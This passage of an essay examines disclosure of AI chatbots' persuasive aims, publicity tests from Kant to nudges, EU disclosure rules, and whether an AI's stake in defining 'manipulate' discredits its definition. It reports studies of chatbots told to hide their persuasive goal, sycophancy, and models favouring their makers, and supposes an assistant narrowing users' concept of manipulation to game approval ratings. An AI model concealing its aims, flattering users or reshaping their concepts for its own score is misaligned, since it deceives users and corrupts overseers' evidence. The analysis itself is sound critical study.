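At the end of the proposed experiment on "manipulate", researchers tell participants what each assistant did and check whether the participants keep their new concept. This is one kind of publicity test, which an influence passes if someone could openly declare it, with its aims and methods, to the people it affects. If such a test worked, it would easily distinguish argument from manipulation, since people who argue can usually admit that they are arguing.

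### From Kant to nudges

Immanuel Kant proposed a publicity test for politics in 1795. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) quotes his principle that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle someone acts on. Kant imagines a large state that wants to seize a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced this policy, small states would unite against it and other powers might intervene, so the policy would fail. Kant takes that as a sign that the policy is unjust.

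The encyclopedia points out that this reasoning would condemn some just actions. Police can't announce the date of a surprise raid on the mafia, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. It would also let through some unjust ones, since a despot too strong to resist can announce almost any plan and still carry it out. Kant can account for the despot because he thinks that failing the test shows an action is wrong, but passing it doesn't show the action is right. The raid is a harder case for him. In his examples, he asks whether a plan would still work if people knew about it, while his general argument seems to depend on whether an ideal, rational public could accept it. A plan can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

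The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held nearly the opposite view, that secrecy can sometimes make an action right. For example, an occasional lie might do good, but saying so openly would lead people to lie too often. A developer could similarly argue that it should widen its users' concept of abuse quietly because announcing the change would provoke a backlash.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls required people to choose principles of justice on the assumption that everyone would know them. Thaler and Sunstein adapted this idea in *Nudge*, arguing that a government that uses nudges should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. They give the practical reason that such policies cause embarrassment when they are exposed. Their more important reason is that a government that can't defend its methods to people fails to respect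 them and treats them as tools. Sunstein also maintains that nudges are generally transparent.

Critics have found Rawls's principle too weak. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* argues that a nudge can satisfy it and still be unacceptable. De Marco and Douglas (2023) explain in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch want governments to actually inform people of efforts to shape their choices, even if the efforts then work less well. Luc Bovens wants a watchful person to be able to spot each particular nudge.

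### Told, unspoiled or defensible

These writers apply at least three different tests: whether the influencer actually tells people about the influence, whether the influence would still work if people knew about it, and whether the influencer could defend it to them.

An influence can pass any one of these tests and fail another. Suppose an assistant says, "My developer wants me to use 'manipulate' only for lies, so that fewer people complain." It has told the user everything, but it has hardly defended the policy. A companion chatbot might say every evening that it will be sad if its user leaves, and the user might stay despite knowing exactly what it is doing. The influence survives disclosure, but that doesn't make it more defensible. A teacher might give her class a subtly wrong definition to see whether anyone objects. Announcing this beforehand would spoil the exercise, but she could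 easily defend it to the students afterwards.

De Marco and Douglas hold that people can sometimes resist an influence they can't notice, contrary to an assumption that often motivates calls for disclosure. In a cafeteria that puts salad at eye level, someone who came for cake can take it without ever thinking about the layout. Similarly, a user who is certain that hidden buttons are manipulative may ignore an assistant's narrower use of the word without noticing it. Disclosure probably matters most for people whose concept of manipulation is still unsettled.

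### One chatbot, three disclosures

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the effects of disclosure. Each of 1,500 UK adults rated their attitude to one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and then answered the same questions again. The survey described the conversation as outreach from a campaign. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence without telling them that this was its goal.

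The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in. Only the text around the chat window differed.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A card and a banner saying that they were chatting with an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's goal, method and instructions, including the instruction to conceal its goal | 6.3 points |

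The AI label made no meaningful difference, and the experiment ruled out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 97.8 percent of those who saw it remembered it. But it gave them little new information, because even in the group without a label, 98 percent knew they had talked to an AI.

Showing people the goal and instructions roughly halved the shift. These people looked harder for flaws in the chatbot's arguments and rated it as colder and more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier. About 15 percent openly disagreed with it in the chat, compared with 7 percent of people who saw no label. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

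The experiment has several limits. It measured attitudes rather than concepts, and it tested only one model with one persuasive prompt. Its 60 issues were ones on which an earlier experiment had found relatively strong persuasion. The third group saw the goal, the method and the instruction to conceal together, so the experiment can't show which of them had the most effect. People had to stay for at least two rounds, whereas someone who reads that a campaign's chatbot wants to change their opinion might normally close the window. No group had a neutral conversation, so part of each shift may come from thinking about the policy or from giving the answer that the researchers seemed to want.

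### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and for chatbots it requires roughly what the second group saw. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires companies to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that companies should read this exception narrowly, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

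Other parts of Article 50 cover deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. No part of the article requires a company to disclose what its chatbot is meant to achieve or whose instructions it follows. The assistant that told its user the fitness app had not manipulated them would comply as long as the user knew they were talking to an AI.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's separate rules on political advertising, which don't apply to chatbots, as a better model. They require an advertisement to name its sponsor and to explain how it uses any personal data to target people.

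### Labels and warnings elsewhere

Labels had little effect in most other recent experiments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as paying college athletes. Some read that an expert AI had written it, some read that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, although 92 percent of those who saw a label believed it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot reduced unfounded beliefs by about as much when it was presented as an AI as when it was presented as an "expert".

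There are exceptions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier work, describes mixed results, including an experiment in which people found identical arguments less persuasive when labeled as written by AI than when labeled as written by a human. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a Covid conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points if they knew they were talking to an AI, but by about 13 points if they believed the researchers' false claim that they were talking to a human, such as a journalist.

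Warnings about persuasion or bias have had more varied effects. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that developers and others can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side. The warning cut the change in participants' political attitudes by 48 percent. Also telling some participants which way their chatbot would argue made no significant further difference.

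DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a more hostile warning, which told people that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party. ChatGPT then tried to correct economic misconceptions that participants held, such as the belief that a government's budget works like a household's. It was 28 percent less persuasive when participants had read the warning first.

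*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be legal, while an assistant suggested slanted ways to continue. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them didn't notice. Warning them before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect.

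One possible explanation is that people can argue with a chatbot's claims but find it harder to argue with sentences they have accepted as their own. If that is right, a general warning might do little to protect users from an assistant that uses "manipulate" in a narrow sense without saying so, because that assistant gives them a way of talking, much as the writing assistant did.

### What was lost when the effect halved

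The experiment doesn't support reading the fall from about 13 points to 6.3 as a measure of manipulation and the remaining 6.3 points as a measure of honest argument.

Some of the lost effect may well have been manipulation. People who take a chatbot for a neutral source will assume it would mention important facts on the other side. Once they learn that it is picking facts to win them over, they should give those facts less weight, even if every one is true. The disclosure could have protected people from this one-sided selection. It can't have worked mainly by protecting them from falsehoods, because an automated check rated 95.7 percent of the chatbot's claims as accurate.

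But the warnings may also have made people distrust good arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read something about a model's politics that had no bearing on whether its arguments were sound. They then resisted its corrections, even though it had been instructed to remain truthful. If the economists' consensus is right, the warning left these people further from the truth. Orchinik and Rand's general warning is true of every chatbot, so it would presumably reduce an honest chatbot's influence too.

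An average can't distinguish these two effects. In the invented figures below, a chatbot uses both strong and weak arguments.

| | Shift from strong arguments | Shift from weak arguments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Disclosure makes people more discerning | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Disclosure makes people distrust everything | 8 | 4 | 6 |

Disclosure halves the average in both cases, but only the discerning people have become better at judging arguments. Researchers could find out which is happening by varying both disclosure and the quality of the arguments.

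Prejudiced listeners are a serious problem for the idea that honest influence survives disclosure. Suppose a supporter of Carmita Wood had told a judge in 1975 that she herself was a feminist campaigner, and he had then taken her arguments half as seriously. The supporter's influence would have shrunk because of his prejudice, not because she had manipulated anyone. We would instead have to ask how a fair-minded listener would respond to the disclosure, which no survey can measure directly. Kant perhaps did something similar with his ideal public.

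This doesn't show that the remaining influence was legitimate either. About a fifth of the people who saw the instructions didn't correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. Those who did remember it knew the chatbot was leaving things out, but not what it was leaving out. A person can also give in to pressure they fully understand, as a parent might when the teenager nags for a phone.

### What to disclose about a meaning

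Knowing that an assistant wants to persuade them would put the app user on guard, but it wouldn't give them the wider meaning of "manipulate" or the example of the man who sulks until his sister lends him money. A disclosure about meaning therefore has to contain more than a statement of intent. A full one might read:

"I'm suggesting that we call something manipulation only if it involves a lie, but that isn't the settled meaning. Many people also count hiding how to cancel, and by their definition this app manipulated you. The narrow meaning helps companies that bury their cancel buttons. It would also help the company that made me, because I have a rule against manipulating you. The firm that runs this service told me to use the narrow meaning."

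Saying that the meaning is a proposal stops the user from accepting it as a correction, the way Burge's patient accepted his doctor's correction. Giving the rival meaning and its consequences lets the user judge the proposal for themselves. Saying who benefits from the proposal tells them where to look for reasons the assistant may have left out. Disclosing the instruction matters because the user might otherwise take the assistant's preference for the narrow meaning as evidence that most people share it.

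Disclosing the rival meaning helps even a user who trusts the assistant completely, because they can compare it with the proposed one. Disclosing the interest and the instruction mainly affects how much the user trusts the assistant, so it is more likely to make them dismiss a good proposal. That is a reason to put the rival meaning first and keep the rest factual.

One sentence giving the rival meaning is usually enough, since six sentences like these would be tedious for every adjective. The user can then ask who benefits. But the assistant should volunteer any instruction it has been given about a disputed meaning, because a user who doesn't suspect one won't ask.

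A firm might reply that its instructions are confidential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem with government documents, where explaining why a document is secret, or even admitting that it exists, can reveal what is in it. A government can still publish and defend a general rule about when its agencies may refuse to answer. An AI company could likewise publish a rule about which instructions its customers may keep private. It would be hard to defend a rule that let customers hide instructions about what "manipulation" means, because the people reading the answers are the ones who might need to complain of it.

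### Habit, false disclosures and unknown influences

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. Their participants saw it once, on a card that stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds. Someone who sees the same banner every day may ignore it, as people often ignore cookie notices. Using disclosures only where they matter would help, but users might then take the absence of a disclosure as a sign that the assistant has no agenda.

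A disclosure can also be false. Ballot and colleagues falsely labeled a chatbot as human, which made it almost twice as persuasive. An assistant might also admit to a small interest to look candid while concealing a larger one. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the disclosure was reliable because the researchers wrote it and displayed it outside the chat. The chatbot itself was instructed to conceal its goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, which would also let outsiders hold a provider to account for the meanings it promotes.

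An audit of a model's instructions would not reveal an influence that nobody intended. A model may have picked up a narrow use of "manipulate" from company websites in its training text, just as Llama 2 picked up a use of "democracy" from Chinese state media. Its developer could sincerely say that it gave the model no instruction about the word, and the model may not be able to report the influence either.

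A developer can disclose what its model does without knowing why. It could give the model and a varied sample of people the same borderline cases and publish the results. If people call a hidden cancel button manipulative 60 percent of the time and the model does so 20 percent of the time, users can see the gap without anyone explaining it or admitting to it. The developer would then have to defend what the model means by "manipulative" or change it.

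## Whether an AI's stake in a definition discredits it

When an assistant discloses that its developer has an interest in a narrow meaning of "manipulate", a user may reply, "Well, you would say that." This reply begins a genealogical debunking argument, which uses the origin of a belief or concept to remove the reason to trust it. If such arguments work easily, people could dismiss many definitions without examining them, because AI companies also have a stake in what counts as harm, bias and safety.

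### What an origin can show

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill that would have produced it whether or not it was true. The belief could still be true, and one species does grow wild there, but the person has lost their reason for holding it and needs to look it up.

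The argument combines a claim about what caused a belief with a claim that the cause doesn't track the truth. In the evolutionary version, natural selection shaped people's values by favouring whatever helped them reproduce, which need not be what is right. Local versions target one group of values, such as the desire for retribution. Global versions target all of morality, which may leave people with no sound values from which to correct the rest.

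The standard objection is that such arguments commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a belief is false from its origin. Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* gives an ancient example. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes observed that people imagine gods with human bodies, and that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods like horses. This makes Greek theology look foolish, but it doesn't prove that the gods don't look human. Srinivasan also recounts that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach insisted on separating how someone discovered a theory from whether it was justified. He was apparently responding to the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

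A careful debunker avoids the fallacy by concluding only that a belief is unjustified, as in the baobab case. Srinivasan doubts that even this weaker conclusion follows when the target is a whole moral outlook. A critic might say she holds her feminist beliefs because leftists taught her to, while she would say she holds them because she has reflected on women's experiences. Deciding which description is right already requires a view about whether the beliefs are any good. The critic's own standards of justification also came from somewhere, so the argument applies to them too.

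These objections have less force against a suspicion about an AI system, because researchers can test what influences its answers, whereas they cannot rerun human evolution. They can change whose product a question is about, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer changes.

### Discrediting a concept

*Debunking Concepts* (Queloz, 2023) argues that a concept's history can discredit it, even though a concept, unlike a belief, can't be false. This doesn't always involve casting doubt on people's beliefs. A concept may turn out to refer to nothing, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, and then beliefs that assume the thing exists become doubtful too. A concept may also group things in a way that doesn't match how the world is organised, or serve a purpose that the person using it doesn't share. Queloz calls discrediting a concept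 on this last ground ethical debunking.

His example of ethical debunking is a young woman who comes to suspect that the concept of chastity now mainly serves men who want to restrain women's sexual behaviour. She stops running her life by claims about who is chaste, without concluding that they are false or even unjustified. Honour may have lost its point in a different way, because people who can call the police have less need of it. On one account, it arose among people whose cattle were easy to steal and who had no police, so a reputation for avenging small thefts protected them.

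A concept's history can also count in its favour. Queloz argues in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* that tracing a concept to an important practical need can vindicate it. People need the concept of causation, for example, because they want to change things and are able to. Whether a history vindicates or discredits a concept depends partly on who is judging it, since a purpose that one person rejects may be important to another.

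The narrow meaning of "manipulate", which covers only lies, refers to something real, because people do lie to one another. If anything discredits this meaning, it is the purpose it serves. A company that wants a clear limit on its liability has a good reason to adopt it, while a user who wants to recognise hidden cancel buttons has a good reason not to. The user would still have that reason if a consumer charity had invented the narrow meaning by mistake. The meaning's origin is mainly a clue to where its problems might be, and the user needs to judge how well the concept serves them now.

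### Williams's test

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a stricter rule, which *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) explains. Under his Critical Theory Principle, people's acceptance of a justification for power counts for nothing if the power itself produced that acceptance. Suppose a state's schools teach that the state is just. The pupils believe it because they trust their instructors, and they trust their instructors because they believe a just state appointed them. For Williams, if the pupils have no independent way to assess the instructors' authority, their agreement is no evidence that the state is just.

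Williams says that people have no reason to go on accepting a moral claim once they learn that someone's power is the *sole* reason they accept it. A pupil who has also compared the state with its neighbours may have a reason of her own. If the state fails the test, the pupils' agreement doesn't help its case, but the state may still be just.

Williams wrote about coercive power, so whether his test applies to AI depends on what he was objecting to. Aytac argues that the test detects circular reasoning, which is different from domination. For example, some citizens might support a government only because the way it treats outsiders flatters their sense of who they are. The government's power would then have produced their support without coercing them. Aytac counts this as a flaw in Williams's theory of the state, because the citizens reason badly but nobody dominates them. For AI systems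 it is an advantage, because a test for circular reasoning can apply where there is no coercion.

Suppose a developer reports that 95 percent of its users say the assistant has never manipulated them. If the assistant taught those users that only lies count as manipulation, the survey is nearly worthless as a defence. Their approval is circular, like endorsement of a change that the change itself produced. The survey would be better evidence if the users had learned the word elsewhere, or had heard the wider meaning and rejected it for reasons they could explain.

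### The pull of approval

To debunk an AI's definition, someone has to show that an interest influenced it. Developers train models partly on human approval, which might encourage sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm what they already believe. In a well-known case, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version tried to please users by validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal.

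This suggests that rewarding approval can make a model more sycophantic, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how this happens. Training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the answers the reward system scores highly. But approval may not be the main cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. Before any training on people's preferences, the models already showed at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Yang and colleagues attribute more of the sycophancy to developers' choice of training data.

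Human raters don't simply reward flattery either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human ratings. The answer that people preferred was more often the more agreeable one, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margins were often largest where agreement was appropriate. It also found that putting a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

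Sycophancy is therefore well established, though its causes are less clear. But it does not explain the narrow meaning of "manipulate" well. A user who asks whether an app manipulated them probably hopes to hear yes, and a sycophantic assistant would say so. If the app's designer then asked whether the button was manipulative, the same assistant would say no. Each person would keep the concept that suits them, and neither would learn that the other had a point.

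### The developer's interests

There is also good evidence that some models favour the companies that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and used other models to score how favourable each answer was. They then estimated how much more favourably each company's models discussed their own maker, adjusting for the fact that some models are more favourable to every company and some stories are worse than others. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means the most extreme possible.

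| Models from | Favouritism towards own company |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta, Google | No clear evidence |

One of the most favourable answers resembles the fitness app case. A customer had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem, and Claude Opus 4.7 called it "a service quality issue, not a trust-breaking one". The model may have been right, but it chose a category under which less is required of the company. Finke and Casper selected this example because it was extreme, and most answers would be far less favourable.

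These findings don't explain why the favouritism exists. A company might train it in deliberately, or cause it by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing. A model might also develop a goal of protecting its maker without anyone intending it. At each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model showed the least. This may be progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

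*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in answers that users would take as neutral. A user says they are thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. The company's name shouldn't affect the answer, but Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Claude often mentioned its conflict of interest in its reasoning but rarely admitted that the conflict had changed its estimate, so an assistant can mention an interest and still fail to correct for it.

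These experiments measured how models discuss news and estimate probabilities, and neither tested definitions. They make it reasonable to suspect that a developer's interests could affect how its model uses "manipulate", but they don't show that this has happened.

### Changing the word to meet the goal

A third possible incentive is more worrying but has less evidence behind it. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant whenever a user answers no to the question "Did the assistant manipulate you?" Out of every 100 users, the assistant lies to 2 and hides options from another 18. If all of them notice, 20 will answer yes if they count hiding options as manipulation, but only 2 will if they count only lies. The assistant could improve its score by treating people better, or by persuading them that only lies count. The same would be true of a goal defined by what people call "good" or "harm".

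Carroll and colleagues describe the general form of this incentive, in which a system gains by influencing users now to make later rewards easier to get. They add that systems that can easily influence people will often have such incentives. But they are writing about users' psychological states in general, so extending their claim to the meanings of words is a hypothesis. Whether the incentive arises also depends on how the assistant is trained. If a developer scores each answer separately, training doesn't reward an assistant for changing a word's meaning in a way that helps it a month later. Training would reward this if the developer scored whole relationships with users, or asked for a rating at the end of a long conversation.

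### What an interested recommendation is worth

Proof that an AI has a stake in a definition changes how strongly its recommendation counts as evidence, but doesn't show that the definition is bad. A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate the size of that change.

Suppose 30 percent of proposed revisions to a concept are improvements, so before hearing any advice, a user gives a new proposal a 30 percent chance of being one. A disinterested adviser recommends 80 percent of the improvements and 20 percent of the rest. An interested adviser, which gains from the revisions whether or not they are good, recommends 90 percent of the improvements and 80 percent of the rest.

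| Adviser | Improvements recommended | Other revisions recommended | Chance that a recommended revision is an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 24/38, or about 0.63 |
| Interested | 27 of 30 | 56 of 70 | 27/83, or about 0.33 |

The disinterested adviser's recommendation roughly doubles the user's confidence that the revision is an improvement. The interested adviser's recommendation raises it only from 0.30 to 0.33. Since confidence doesn't fall, "you would say that" justifies ignoring the recommendation but not believing the opposite. The interested adviser is more informative when it declines to recommend a revision that would benefit it, which lowers the user's confidence to about 0.18.

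Unlike a recommendation, an argument that the user can check is equally strong whoever offers it. Suppose the user tests the proposed definition on cases of their own, and that improvements pass this test 90 percent of the time and other revisions 30 percent. Passing then triples the odds that the revision is an improvement, whoever proposed it. After the interested adviser's recommendation, a pass raises the probability of an improvement from 0.33 to about 0.59. The user should choose the cases, though, because an interested adviser will offer the ones its definition handles well.

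The user won't know a real adviser's figures. Finke and Casper's results can't supply them, but they suggest that current models are much less biased than this imaginary adviser. A rival company's model can also have a stake in the definition. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both tell their models not to manipulate users, and both could more easily claim success if people counted only lies as manipulation.

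The user with the fitness app should therefore give little weight to the assistant's bare statement that manipulation requires a lie. The assistant argues that companies need a rule they can follow, but this argument fails because companies could also follow a rule that cancelling must be easy. The developer's stake gave the user a good reason to check the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. If the assistant instead said that the app had manipulated them, the user should check that argument too. They might trust the assistant more because it spoke against its developer's interest, but a sycophantic assistant would give the same answer.

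### When the checker learned its concepts from the AI

Checking a definition works only if the user has concepts learned independently of the assistant. Someone who had talked to the same assistant since childhood might have learned "honest", "pressure" and "free choice" from it, along with "manipulate". If they tested the narrow meaning of "manipulate" on the hidden cancel button, it would pass, because they also learned that a choice is free if nobody lied about it. A bad definition would pass their test as often as a good one. In the calculation, if both kinds of revision pass 90 percent of the time, the chance stays at 0.33 however carefully the user checks.

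Williams's pupils, who had no independent way to assess their instructors, were in this position. It doesn't follow that such a person should distrust all their value concepts. That would be a global debunking argument, and it would apply equally to everyone, since everyone learns their first concepts from somebody. Yet most people can still find faults in what their parents taught them.

People find faults in the concepts they were taught partly because those concepts have to work outside the place where they learned them. Queloz imagines children who grow up partly in virtual reality and learn concepts there that fit the physical world badly. Similarly, the person with the AI-taught concepts will keep losing money to hidden buttons, whatever they call it. They might blame their own carelessness, as the app user did. But if they meet other people who are angry about losing money the same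 way, they have evidence that didn't come from the assistant. It helps if those people learned the word "manipulate" somewhere else, which will become less common if most people learn it from similar assistants.

### Do human concepts have better origins?

Many human concepts also began with someone's interests. Matthew Hale's doctrine that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife served husbands, and it lasted for centuries. But a self-interested origin isn't enough to discredit a concept, because some of the best concepts have one. For example, the women who named sexual harassment in 1975 had a great deal to gain from the new concept.

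Srinivasan suggests that people in a subordinate position may be well placed to see things about their society that others miss, and that problems arise when the wrong people believe they have this advantage. Carmita Wood had a stake in the concept of sexual harassment because she had been harassed, so her stake came with knowledge of what the concept describes. An AI company's interest in a narrow meaning of "manipulate" gives it no comparable insight into what it is like to be manipulated, although its records of users' complaints might.

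Even a concept that has served powerful interests may be worth keeping for some purposes. Srinivasan discusses the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights spread partly because it helped to legitimate Western intervention abroad and did little to challenge inequality. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that one might as well blame justice or love for not having done enough. As Srinivasan reads him, Moyn wants people to keep human rights but stop treating them as the whole of global justice. The narrow meaning of "manipulate" could similarly have a limited role. A regulator might use it to decide which companies to prosecute for lying, while customers kept using the wider meaning in their complaints.

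Human concepts do have the advantage that people with opposing interests have often had a chance to contest them. Employers resisted the concept of sexual harassment in court for years, so its supporters had to produce arguments that could persuade judges who gained nothing from it. Hale's doctrine lasted as long as it did partly because the people it harmed had so little say in the law. Critics can contest an AI's definition in the same way if they hear it, but when an assistant gives it privately to one user at a time, the people with the most reason to object usually aren't there.
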